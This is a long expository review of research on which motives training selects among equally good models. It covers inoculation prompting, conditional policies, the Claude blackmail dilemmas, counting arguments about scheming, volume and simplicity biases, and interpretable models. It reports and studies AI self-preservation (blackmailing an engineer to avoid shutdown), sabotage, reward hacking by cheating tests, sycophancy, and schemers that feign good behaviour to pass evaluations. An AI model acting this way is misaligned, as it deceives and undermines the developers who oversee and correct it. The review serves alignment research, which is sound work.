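Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used two deliberately ambiguous datasets. In one, a user proposes the greatest common divisor of some numbers, and the model praises the user, agrees, and works through the problem. Because the user is always right, the answers fit both "agree when the user is right" and "always agree", which differ only when the user is wrong.

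Ordinary fine-tuning made a small model, Gemma 2B, more inclined to agree with wrong answers. Most instructions that told it during training that the user was correct reduced this tendency, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the same kind of problem. Surprisingly, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

The other data set contained restaurant reviews that a model had to rate from 0 to 4. Reviews that mentioned the ambience always had a rating of 3 or 4, and the rest had 2 or less. The model could do well by judging the whole review or by relying on the mention of ambience. Fine-tuning on this ambiguous data lowered the model's accuracy on reviews with the opposite pattern. The best instruction, which told the model during training to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambience, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

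Wichers and colleagues also fine-tuned a model entirely on programs that cheated by returning the answer to one visible test case. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model became better at writing correct programs than it had been before training. They suggest that it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

They averaged these results over at least five random seeds, and at least ten for the reviews. Averaging makes the estimated effect more reliable, but these averages, like those from the grid worlds, do not show whether different seeds led to different motives.

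Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing an instruction by how strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of their five tests, this strength had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.90 with how well the instruction later worked. In the fifth, no instruction brought out any cheating before training, but some still worked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that instructions for emergent misalignment often fail to bring it out before training, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests.

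### Good behaviour only where training rewards it

The experiments so far let training determine which motive a model acquires. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) instead built two policies into one model and observed which one reinforcement learning selected.

The researchers started with Gemma 3 1B, a model with a billion weights, and gave it multiple-choice science questions labelled A or B. The questions were the same under both labels. One policy, called Alice, answers correctly under label A and refuses to answer under label B. The other, Bob, does the reverse. They fine-tuned the model on 1,500 examples, half from each policy, with each answer beginning with the policy's name. Afterwards the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest.

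They then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy under label B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on label B had the opposite effect. These results held on average over five seeds, and the researchers found the same basic pattern in three other models, the largest with 27 billion weights.

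Alice and Bob are not in the same Rashomon set, because Bob earns less reward on the training questions. But a policy that answers correctly under both labels would tie with Alice, and a result about tied policies in the same paper applies to it. In a simplified model of training, each policy i has a share wᵢ of the answers, proportional to exp(ηᵢ), and an average training reward rᵢ. If R is the average reward of the whole mixture, training changes ηᵢ at the rate

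wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

Any policy with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger share grows faster.

Suppose Alice starts with 50% of the answers, Bob with 40%, and a third policy, Carol, with 10%. Carol answers correctly under both labels, so on label A Alice and Carol each receive a reward of 1 while Bob receives 0. By the time Bob's share has fallen to 1%, the equation gives Alice about 96% and Carol 3%. Carol is the policy the developer wants and never gives a wrong answer, but its share shrinks because it started smaller than Alice's. This calculation assumes that training changes only the shares and not the policies, which is much simpler than what happens in a real network. It also doesn't explain why one motive would start with a larger share than another.

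In a larger version, Barzdukas and colleagues used six labels and built a model that, after training on any three, refuses to answer under the other three. In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. A developer who kept retraining the model on the latest tasks would see good results every time, but the model would still fail on the next year's tasks.

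These models appear to want to do well only where someone is scoring them. But the researchers introduced this conditional behaviour deliberately, and the labels made the training tasks easy for the models to recognise. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can preserve and strengthen such behaviour, but not that ordinary training creates it.

### Training on reasons

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that language models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in Anthropic's model, Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that training on answers that showed the same actions could have very different effects.

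Their main tests were three such dilemmas, which offered the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time. The researchers generated about 10,000 similar dilemmas with answers in which the AI declined the harmful option, and fine-tuned the model on them. This reduced the rate only to 15%.

The researchers then generated new answers with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI still declined the harmful option in these answers, but it discussed the ethics of the choice more often. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when they cut every data set to 8,000 examples, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

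Declining to blackmail someone fits many motives. An AI might object to blackmail or just be getting on with another task. Reasons in the training answers make some motives fit the data better than others, so they are additional data, not just a new presentation of the same data. These models therefore do not belong to one Rashomon set. The reasons were also part of the answer that a user would see, and a model can learn to write good reasons without acting on them.

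The strongest evidence against that possibility comes from training on a different kind of situation. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The AI has no harmful action to decline in these conversations, so the model can't be copying a refusal. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of cases resembling it. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

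They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a similar method. Researchers trained a model on documents that showed AIs behaving either well or badly. The documents about bad behaviour made the model less aligned in situations similar to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests of chats and agents, the two kinds of document led to similar scores. The two studies do not directly contradict each other,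 because their documents, models and tests differed, but Anthropic's success with documents may not carry over to other training pipelines.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on ethical advice, which show that training generalises further with some data than with others, but not that it usually generalises well.

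Kutasov and colleagues describe a case of poor generalisation in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. The later Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training, scored zero on the same kind of test. But in situations very unlike the training dilemmas, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, a difference that their nearly equal test scores did not reveal. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training data.

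## Counting arguments and what training favours

When several goals would explain a system's training behaviour equally well, one way to guess which goal it has is to count them. If a hundred goals would have produced the same behaviour and only one of them is intended, the system may seem very likely to have an unintended one. Researchers have mostly debated this reasoning in connection with scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later.

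### From many goals to a likely schemer

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out the argument in detail and also doubts part of it. He considers advanced systems that pursue goals coherently and understand their own training. Suppose a developer rewards such a system for the gold coins it collects in each episode, the stretch of activity that training scores. The argument then runs:

1. To earn high reward without scheming, a system needs a fairly specific goal. It could value gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
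2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because earning reward now will help it pursue that goal later.
3. So most of the possible systems that earn high reward are schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The second premise requires scheming to be a good strategy. Carlsmith points out that it may not be if training would change the system's goal anyway, or if the system has little chance of gaining power later.

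Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and is unsure how to justify its last step, which treats training as a random pick among the systems with high reward. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner by counting restaurants. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, the count is poor evidence of where he ate.

A large majority of scheming goals can also be easier to overcome than it looks. In an example with made-up figures, there are 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal. If each training step halved the remaining possibilities, 100 steps could overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But this works only if the halving removes schemers faster than non-schemers. If both earn the same reward in every episode, reward cannot separate them, so training would have to favour non-schemers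 for some other reason.

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up as a schemer with high reward, so without a good reason to think training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He calls this version "unprincipled and informal". He offers what he describes as a gut estimate of about 25% for the probability that a coherently goal-directed system of somewhat more than human ability, trained by ordinary methods on long and varied tasks, would perform well partly in order to gain power.

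### The same argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) parody this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, so more functions overfit than generalise. By the same reasoning, training should produce networks that overfit.

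In one of their examples, a network learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit the training set. Almost all of these functions get almost all the problems outside the training set wrong, but the trained network generalises.

Networks can fail in this way. Belrose and Pope describe experiments by Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do badly on held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinarily trained networks scored 98.5%, although poisoned networks existed nearby in the space of weights.

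Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nobody has a reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. The intended goal gets 1% if it is counted as one of 100 possible goals, but 50% if the only two options are "the intended goal" and "some other goal".

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 essay, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. There is no single answer, because "random" has no definite meaning until we say how we choose the chord. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre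 at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random.

One reader objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the possible goals under almost any reasonable measure. The essay's author replied that this only counts the ways of measuring goals, and compared it to evolution. Perhaps very few of the DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how training works.

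Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right things to count. They think a network learns many habits that different situations activate, and that people may then describe the result as a goal. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since natural selection could not have favoured one aim over the other where most of the dots were flies. They answer that selection only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations an animal is likely to meet. That answer does not help much with a distribution shift. The CoinRun agents may have had only habits, but they still ran past the coin when researchers moved it.

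The essay concludes that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's estimate of 25% is higher partly because it assumes a system that is already coherently goal-directed and aware of its situation.

### Counting programs instead of functions

In the discussion that followed, Hubinger argued that a proper count does not predict overfitting, because simple functions can be implemented in more ways. Suppose every program is a string of 20 bits. If the rule "take red things" needs only eight bits, the other 12 can be anything, so 2^12 = 4,096 programs express it. Each additional bit a rule needs halves that number, so only four programs express a rule that needs 18 bits.

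Complicated rules outnumber simple ones, with roughly 2^K rules at a length of K bits. If each of these has a weight of about 2^(−K), the rules of each length have about the same total weight. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports this pattern in small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, which could compute any of 2^128 functions. The researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting functions. They estimated that, even in a version with a weaker preference for simplicity, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

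Training data then favour the simple rule. A complicated rule that can fit only by luck has about a 50% chance of matching each yes-or-no answer, so only about one such rule in a billion matches 30 answers. If a simple rule produced the answers, it matches all of them. This explains how a network can generalise although most functions that fit the data do not. However, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that a bias towards simplicity helps only if the data are simple in a similar sense.

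The same remedy may not work for scheming. If almost any long-term goal leads a capable system to behave well in training, the data do not eliminate those goals the way they eliminate complicated rules. Steven Byrnes made this point in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. He also argued that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. "The goal is", followed by whatever bits happen to be in memory, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", and nearly all the ways to complete it give unintended goals.

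The parody therefore refutes the idea that training picks evenly among functions, but it does not show that training avoids schemers. Byrnes himself limits the counting argument to systems capable of scheming. For simpler systems, such as the CoinRun agents, he thinks counting provides negligible evidence of danger.

### One intended goal and 99 others

To estimate the probability of a goal, we need to distinguish the number of goals from the volume of weights that implement each one, and both of these from the chance that training reaches those weights. Suppose one intended goal and 99 others all fit the training data. If each bit of simplicity doubles a goal's volume, and the other goals are equally simple except where the table says otherwise, the results are:

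| Assumption | Probability of the intended goal |
|---|---|
| All goals have equal weight | 1/100 = 1% |
| The intended goal is 5 bits simpler | 32/131, about 24% |
| The intended goal is 10 bits simpler | 1,024/1,123, about 91% |
| It is 10 bits simpler, but one unintended goal is 12 bits simpler | 1,024/5,218, about 20% |
| It is 10 bits simpler, but training is 100 times less likely to reach it than its volume suggests | 10.24/109.24, about 9% |

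The intended goal becomes more likely than all the others combined once it is about 6.6 bits simpler than each of them. But a preference for simplicity can also favour an unintended goal, as in the fourth row, if that is the simplest goal that fits. The last row shows why a measure of volume alone, such as the Rashomon ratio, does not give the probability that training will find a particular solution.

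No one knows how to calculate the number of bits a real system needs to represent a goal. Researchers can describe the intended goal in words, but the number of bits depends on what the network has already learned. A language model trained on human writing may need far fewer extra bits to represent "be helpful" than a network that starts from random weights.

### Does training follow volume?

If training reached every low-loss weight setting about equally often, the probability of getting a particular kind of solution would depend on how much of the low-loss region it fills. According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise well because good solutions fill much more of this region than bad ones, so training is more likely to find them.

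*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two tests with opposite results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network got every training example right, and these networks generalised worse than ordinarily trained ones. Yang and colleagues estimated volumes with a method from molecular physics and found that the largest region of good solutions often generalised as well as ordinary training or better. Peleg and Hein used far less data, at most 32 training examples, because guessing weights at random takes far too long with more.

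Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images. Their networks had roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each with only two possible values. They moved through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and made each combination of training and test accuracy less likely the more often it had come up. Once all the combinations came up about equally often, they used the sizes of these corrections to work out how many networks had each one. The advantage of ordinary training over random sampling generally shrank as the number of training images grew.

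So volume seems to predict the outcome better when there is more data. It is unclear what this implies for goals, because even a huge training set may contain few examples that distinguish one goal from another.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measured the volume of weight space around individual networks. They start from a trained network's weights, move in a random direction, and record the distance r at which the outputs have changed by a set amount. With n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^n. For a network with 31 million weights, increasing r by 1% in every direction multiplies the volume by about 10^134,000.

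Rare long directions therefore dominate the average, and a small random sample usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose sample more heavily in directions that seem to matter less to the loss, which gives larger and more accurate estimates. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that random starting weights have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in its neighbourhood.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared ordinary image classifiers with poisoned ones. The poisoned network ended with the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts, and the difference was visible even on training images that both networks handled alike. Volume might therefore distinguish models with equal training performance. But the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, and they do not know how accurate their estimates are. They suggest that the method might one day detect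 scheming, but this is speculative because a poisoned classifier is bad at its task and does not pursue another goal.

Volume can also favour the worse of two solutions. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits using 1%, 10% or 100% of a set of 60,000 images. All the networks fitted the smallest training set, but those trained on more images generalised far better and had much smaller volumes when measured on that set. Training on only those 600 images never produced these better solutions. More data shrank nearly all the volumes, but it shrank those of the poor solutions faster, so the good solutions' volumes became relatively large.

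A developer could face the same difficulty with goals. The intended goal might fit the training data perfectly but occupy too little volume for training to find it until the developer adds situations that rule out competing goals. Fan and colleagues also found exceptions, including in modular arithmetic, where training found solutions with smaller volumes than others that fitted the data. They note that many small solutions of the same kind could together have a large volume.

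### Equal loss, different structure

Singular learning theory, which studies models where many different weights can produce the same behaviour, offers another measure. Scherlis and Belrose describe its main tool for neural networks, the local learning coefficient. Let V(c) be the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss is within c of the lowest value. As c approaches zero,

V(c) ∝ c^λ,

and λ is the coefficient. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the required fit gets closer.

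For example, suppose two solutions each have two weights, x and y, which range from −½ to ½, and both solutions reach a loss of zero. In the first, the loss is x² + y². The weights with loss below c fill a circle of area πc, so λ is 1. In the second, y has no effect and the loss is x². The weights with loss below c fill a strip of area 2√c, so λ is ½. At c = 0.0001, the areas are about 0.0003 and 0.02. If c becomes 100 times smaller, the circle's area shrinks by a factor of 100 and the strip's by a factor of 10.

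Two solutions with the same loss can thus have very different volumes because of their structure, and a learner that samples by volume becomes more likely to pick the one with the smaller λ as the required fit to the data gets closer. If every direction in weight space affected the loss, λ would be half the number of weights. Scherlis and Belrose report that researchers have found lower values in practice. However, λ measures complexity, and two equally complex models can have different goals.

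### Simplicity and speed

Carlsmith complains that appeals to simplicity are often vague about what has to be simple, and notes that Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down. A schemer's goal may be very short, but the system also needs the machinery to work out that scheming serves the goal. Carlsmith thinks any advantage from a simpler goal is probably small.

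A schemer's extra reasoning also takes time. The schemer has to work out that it should play along and keep checking for chances to stop, while a system whose goal is gold coins can just go and get them. Carlsmith suggests that developers could put schemers at a greater disadvantage by putting systems under time pressure during training. He considers it a key question how strongly training penalises extra reasoning, because even a modest penalty could outweigh a very large number of scheming goals. Byrnes agrees that a preference for speed counts against deception but thinks the effect could be tiny.

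Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. This is a reason to expect fewer schemers, but networks learn some sharp distinctions when these improve performance in training.

### The behavioural selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, combines these considerations with the effect of reward. In the model, an AI's decisions are the product of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions. Training strengthens a pattern if the behaviour it causes earns reward. A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI believes will lead to a particular result. It is therefore an as-if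 goal and need not be an internal objective.

To find out which motivations training would strengthen, Mallen draws a diagram of causes and effects. For a coding agent, its actions determine how many tests its program passes and how well a second model rates it. These determine the reward, which determines which patterns still have influence when the developer deploys the agent. That influence in turn affects what happens in the world later. Three families of motivation can earn the maximum reward:

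| Family | Example of what it seeks | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or influence over the deployed AI's behaviour | Keeps doing whatever training would reward |
| Schemers | Paperclips in the distant future, for which the AI needs influence | Tries to gain long-term power |
| Patchworks of narrower drives ("kludges") | Passing tests in some tasks, pleasing the rater in others | Depends on the drives; may resemble training |

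The intended motivation may not be among those that training favours. If some of the tests used in training are wrong, an agent that wants to write correct code will fail them and earn less reward than one that wants to pass tests. Developers can correct the tests or use inoculation prompting to make the instructions match them.

Because all three families earn the same reward, reward alone does not determine which one training produces. Mallen therefore also considers what he calls implicit priors, which include anything besides reward that makes a motivation more or less likely:

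- Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because one general motivation could take fewer weights to represent than many special ones.
- Counting favours schemers over fitness-seekers, because so many long-term goals lead to scheming.
- Speed favours patchworks over both, and fitness-seekers over schemers.
- Disuse may turn a schemer into a reward-seeker, if it never does anything in training except earn reward.
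- Earlier training on human text, and documents that describe how the AI should behave, may favour the intended motivation.

These favour different families, and Mallen does not put numbers on them, so we cannot tell from the model which to expect. He also doubts that training will go far enough to leave only motivations with the maximum reward. Current models often finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have increased their reward.

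Developers also test their systems before release, which is a further round of selection. For example, they might credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and expose itself, but a competent schemer would refuse, because it wants the developer to deploy it. Such tests can therefore remove reward-seekers and leave schemers behind.

One reader of Mallen's essay repeated the objection that counting means nothing without an account of which networks training favours. Another pointed out that companies increasingly shape AIs' motivations with written descriptions of good behaviour, which are hard to fit into Mallen's reward-based model. Mallen replied that the model can cover other kinds of selection, including fine-tuning on text the AI wrote itself.

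The order of events in training is harder for the model to handle. Suppose an AI tries a cheat early on, gets caught a few times and never tries it again. It will miss a subtler version that would have earned more reward, and a diagram of a single episode cannot predict this. Mallen accepts that the model will not be very helpful if chance events in training often have lasting effects like this.

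Like the copying reward, a patchwork of drives towards an AI's own actions can fit any behaviour. Mallen welcomes this breadth because it lets the model treat habits and goals together, but it also means that no behaviour could rule out every patchwork.

In 2026 Mallen clarified that the model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motivations, which may turn out to be the main influence on them. AIs that share memories or communicate with one another could also develop new motivations after release, much as human culture has produced motives that natural selection alone does not explain. He still thinks it matters which motivation causes behaviour that looks the same in training. An AI that cheats on coding tests because it wants reward may find quite new ways to get reward as it becomes more capable, whereas an AI that has only a collection of habits suited to those tests is less likely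 to.

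## Whether an interpretable model of equal accuracy usually exists

Having many good models may also be useful, because some may be simple enough for a person to read. A developer who could read the toy machine's rule would not need to test the machine on a red cube to find out whether it takes red things or round things.

In research on Rashomon sets, "interpretable" usually refers to sparse decision trees, scoring systems or generalised additive models. A scoring system assigns a small whole number of points to each of a few facts about a case and adds them up. A generalised additive model also adds up a score for each feature, but each score can follow any curve. In Rudin's example of predicting whether someone will commit another crime, the risk should fall with age and then level off, which a straight line cannot represent. Her rough standard for a simple model is that it fits on an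 index card or a sheet of paper.

### Simple models close to complex ones

Semenova and colleagues give conditions under which a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. They start with a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it. For example, the complex class might be all linear models and the simpler class all scoring systems. The distance between two models measures how much their outputs differ. The argument then needs two assumptions:

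- Every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ of it.
- The loss is smooth, so that two models within δ of each other have losses that differ by at most Kδ, for some fixed number K.

Suppose the lowest loss is 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05, K is 1 and δ is 0.02. Then any complex model with a loss of 0.23 or less has a simple neighbour with a loss of at most 0.25, so the neighbour is in the Rashomon set too.

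To see how many simple models there must be, picture the Rashomon set as a region and pack it with separate balls of radius δ. Each ball contains a simple model, because there is one within δ of its centre. No simple model can be in two balls at once, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls. A larger set usually has room for more balls. (The balls have to lie entirely inside the region. If one sticks out, its simple model may be too inaccurate to count.)

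Without the first assumption, the simple models might all be in a part of the class where the loss is high. Without the second, a simple model could be very close to a good one and still have a much higher loss.

Some mathematical results support the first assumption. Any function with outputs between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of a function that has only ten different output values. But the regions where the second function takes each value can have very complicated boundaries, so people may be unable to understand it. If the regions must come from a fixed grid, the error bound for a reasonably smooth function shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of regions and d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the bound takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as many regions. A simple model is therefore much more likely to approximate a complex one closely when the data is a table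 with a few columns than when it consists of photographs, which have thousands of inputs.

### A random sample of 526 models

Semenova and colleagues also work through an artificial case in which the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. Suppose there are 100,000 complex models, 1,000 of them are good, and the simple class contains 526 models. The probability that the sample misses every good model is

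(99,000/100,000) × (98,999/99,999) × … × (98,475/99,475).

None of the 526 factors is larger than 0.99, so the product is at most 0.99^526, or about 0.5%. The probability that the simple class contains at least one good model is therefore about 99.5%. A sample of 459 would be enough for 99%, but the larger sample leaves room for a further 0.5% risk that the training data are misleading.

A "good" model here has low loss on future cases. If the simple class contains such a model, an analyst can search that class alone. With 10,000 training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the best simple model's training loss will exceed the lowest loss any complex model could achieve on future cases by at most the tolerance plus about 1.6 percentage points. A class of only 526 models also limits overfitting.

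The required sample grows quickly as good models become rarer. If 5% of the complex models are good, 104 simple models are enough for the same guarantee, but if 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. For the largest ratios Semenova and colleagues measured for decision trees, around 10^-37 %, a random sample would need about 5 × 10^39 trees. So when shallow trees do well on real data, they must be much better placed than a random sample.

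The researchers acknowledge that nobody would choose a simple class at random, that no one can check whether the simple class contains a model that will be good on future cases, and that most of their other conditions are hard to verify in practice. Their theorems are best read as a reason to look for a simple model. The researchers suggest running several standard methods first and putting more effort into the search if those methods perform alike.

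### How noise leads to simpler models

In 2023 Semenova, Chen, Parr and Rudin argued that noisy outcomes favour simple models. Rudin and colleagues summarise the argument in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample of data to the next.
2. Training loss becomes a worse guide to future loss, so it is easier to overfit.
3. The analyst notices the overfitting, perhaps by testing models on held-out data, and switches to a simpler class.
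4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best.

If a model is wrong on 1% of cases in the long run, its error rate on a sample of 1,000 cases will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points. If it is wrong on 30%, the typical deviation is about 1.4 points. An analyst could therefore easily mistake luck for a real one-point improvement when the error rate is 30%, but probably not when it is 1%.

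The argument depends partly on the analyst, who makes the decision in the third step. Noise does not always enlarge a Rashomon set directly. In linear regression, for example, the formula for the set's volume does not include the outcomes. The fourth step concerns the Rashomon ratio, which can rise while the number of good models falls.

A Rashomon set can also be large when the data contain little noise. Rudin and colleagues mention a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the right answers are rarely in doubt. Almost any method does well on it because the digits look so different from one another.

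### The credit-scoring competition

In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO, together with Google and several universities, held a competition to explain "black box" models, which are too complicated for people to read. The competition used the credit histories on which Rudin and colleagues compared seven kinds of model. They report that the organisers thought no interpretable model could be accurate on this data. The table shows four of the seven and two small models fitted to the same data.

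| Model | Easy to read? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a vote among many trees) | No | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | No | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (a sum of many trees) | No | 72.3% |
| Decision tree with seven leaves | Yes | About 72% |
| Additive model with 11 features | Yes | 72.3% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | Yes | 73.8% |

The two-layer model gives a small score to each group of related features, such as those about late payments, then combines the scores. Its lead over the neural network is within the margins of error, which are about two percentage points for each, but the readable models only have to match the others' accuracy, and they do. They were also quick to find, with one program producing the tree in 8.1 seconds and another producing the model with 11 features in 3.15 seconds.

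The tree and the 11-feature additive model are both accurate, but the tree predicts from combinations of features, while the additive model scores each feature separately. Two people who each read one of these models could reach different conclusions about why borrowers default, which was Breiman's original worry.

Rudin and colleagues report very similar results for many other tables of data. They add that learning methods so rarely differ much on tables that other researchers had to compile a special collection of "hard" data sets. Since such data sets do exist, equal accuracy is usual but not certain.

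### The dispute over accuracy and simplicity

Breiman believed that analysts generally had to choose between accuracy and simplicity, which he called the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin thinks Breiman was wrong because of the Rashomon effect, which he also named. If a data set has many different good models, some of them are likely to be simple.

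She also argues that he judged all decision trees by the ones his own program, CART, could find. CART dates from 1984 and builds a tree by rules of thumb, without searching for the best tree overall. It rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set. Computers in 1984 were too slow to do much better, but current programs can find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), made a similar objection when Breiman's essay came out. He had found that models using 27 to 36 characteristics of a borrower performed equally well. His preferred scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had fitted to the same data. Breiman replied that Hoadley's case was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm for noisy data.

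Her own experience supports this. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using repair dispatchers' notes and electrical records dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But engineers could read the regression models, and their comments helped her team correct the data and restate the problem, which made the predictions more accurate.

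Part of this dispute is about what counts as simple. Rudin suspects that Breiman had in mind only linear models and CART trees, and she agrees that there is a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy if those are the only simple models allowed. Her standard also allows curves and carefully optimised trees, which makes it easier for a simple model to be accurate. Anyone would call a seven-leaf tree readable, but some people may not say the same of a page covered with curves.

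### Images and language

Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems. She considers language and image recognition to be problems without noise, and accepts that enormously complex neural networks dominate both.

However, a lack of noise does not explain why language needs complex models. Text is not fully predictable, since many words could follow "she opened the". Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, roughly estimated that an ordinary language model with unlimited size and data would still have a prediction loss of 1.86 nats per token, which is as much uncertainty as a choice among six equally likely tokens. Predicting text is therefore noisy by Rudin's definition, yet no one has written a good language model small enough to fit on an index card. The likelier explanation is that the assumption of closeness fails, because a model that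 predicts text well has to contain a great deal of information, and no model that fits on a card comes close to it.

For language models, researchers therefore use a weaker standard. They train networks whose individual parts have roles people can describe, although the whole network is far too large to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several ways to do this, including designs that make a network's weights, features or attention sparse.

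### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code. After every training step, they set most of the weights to zero and kept only the largest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could perform it when every other part was frozen at its average activity. Among models with equal training loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones.

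One model's circuit for closing quotations has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another identifies its type. An attention component then copies the type to the end of the text.

The researchers also predicted a failure in another model by reading its circuit. The model computed how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

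These sparse networks match ordinary ones in loss, but Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of comparable ability. They had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. For a fixed network size, making the weights sparser improved interpretability but worsened the loss. A more interpretable network of equal accuracy may therefore exist even when finding it would take too much computing to be practical.

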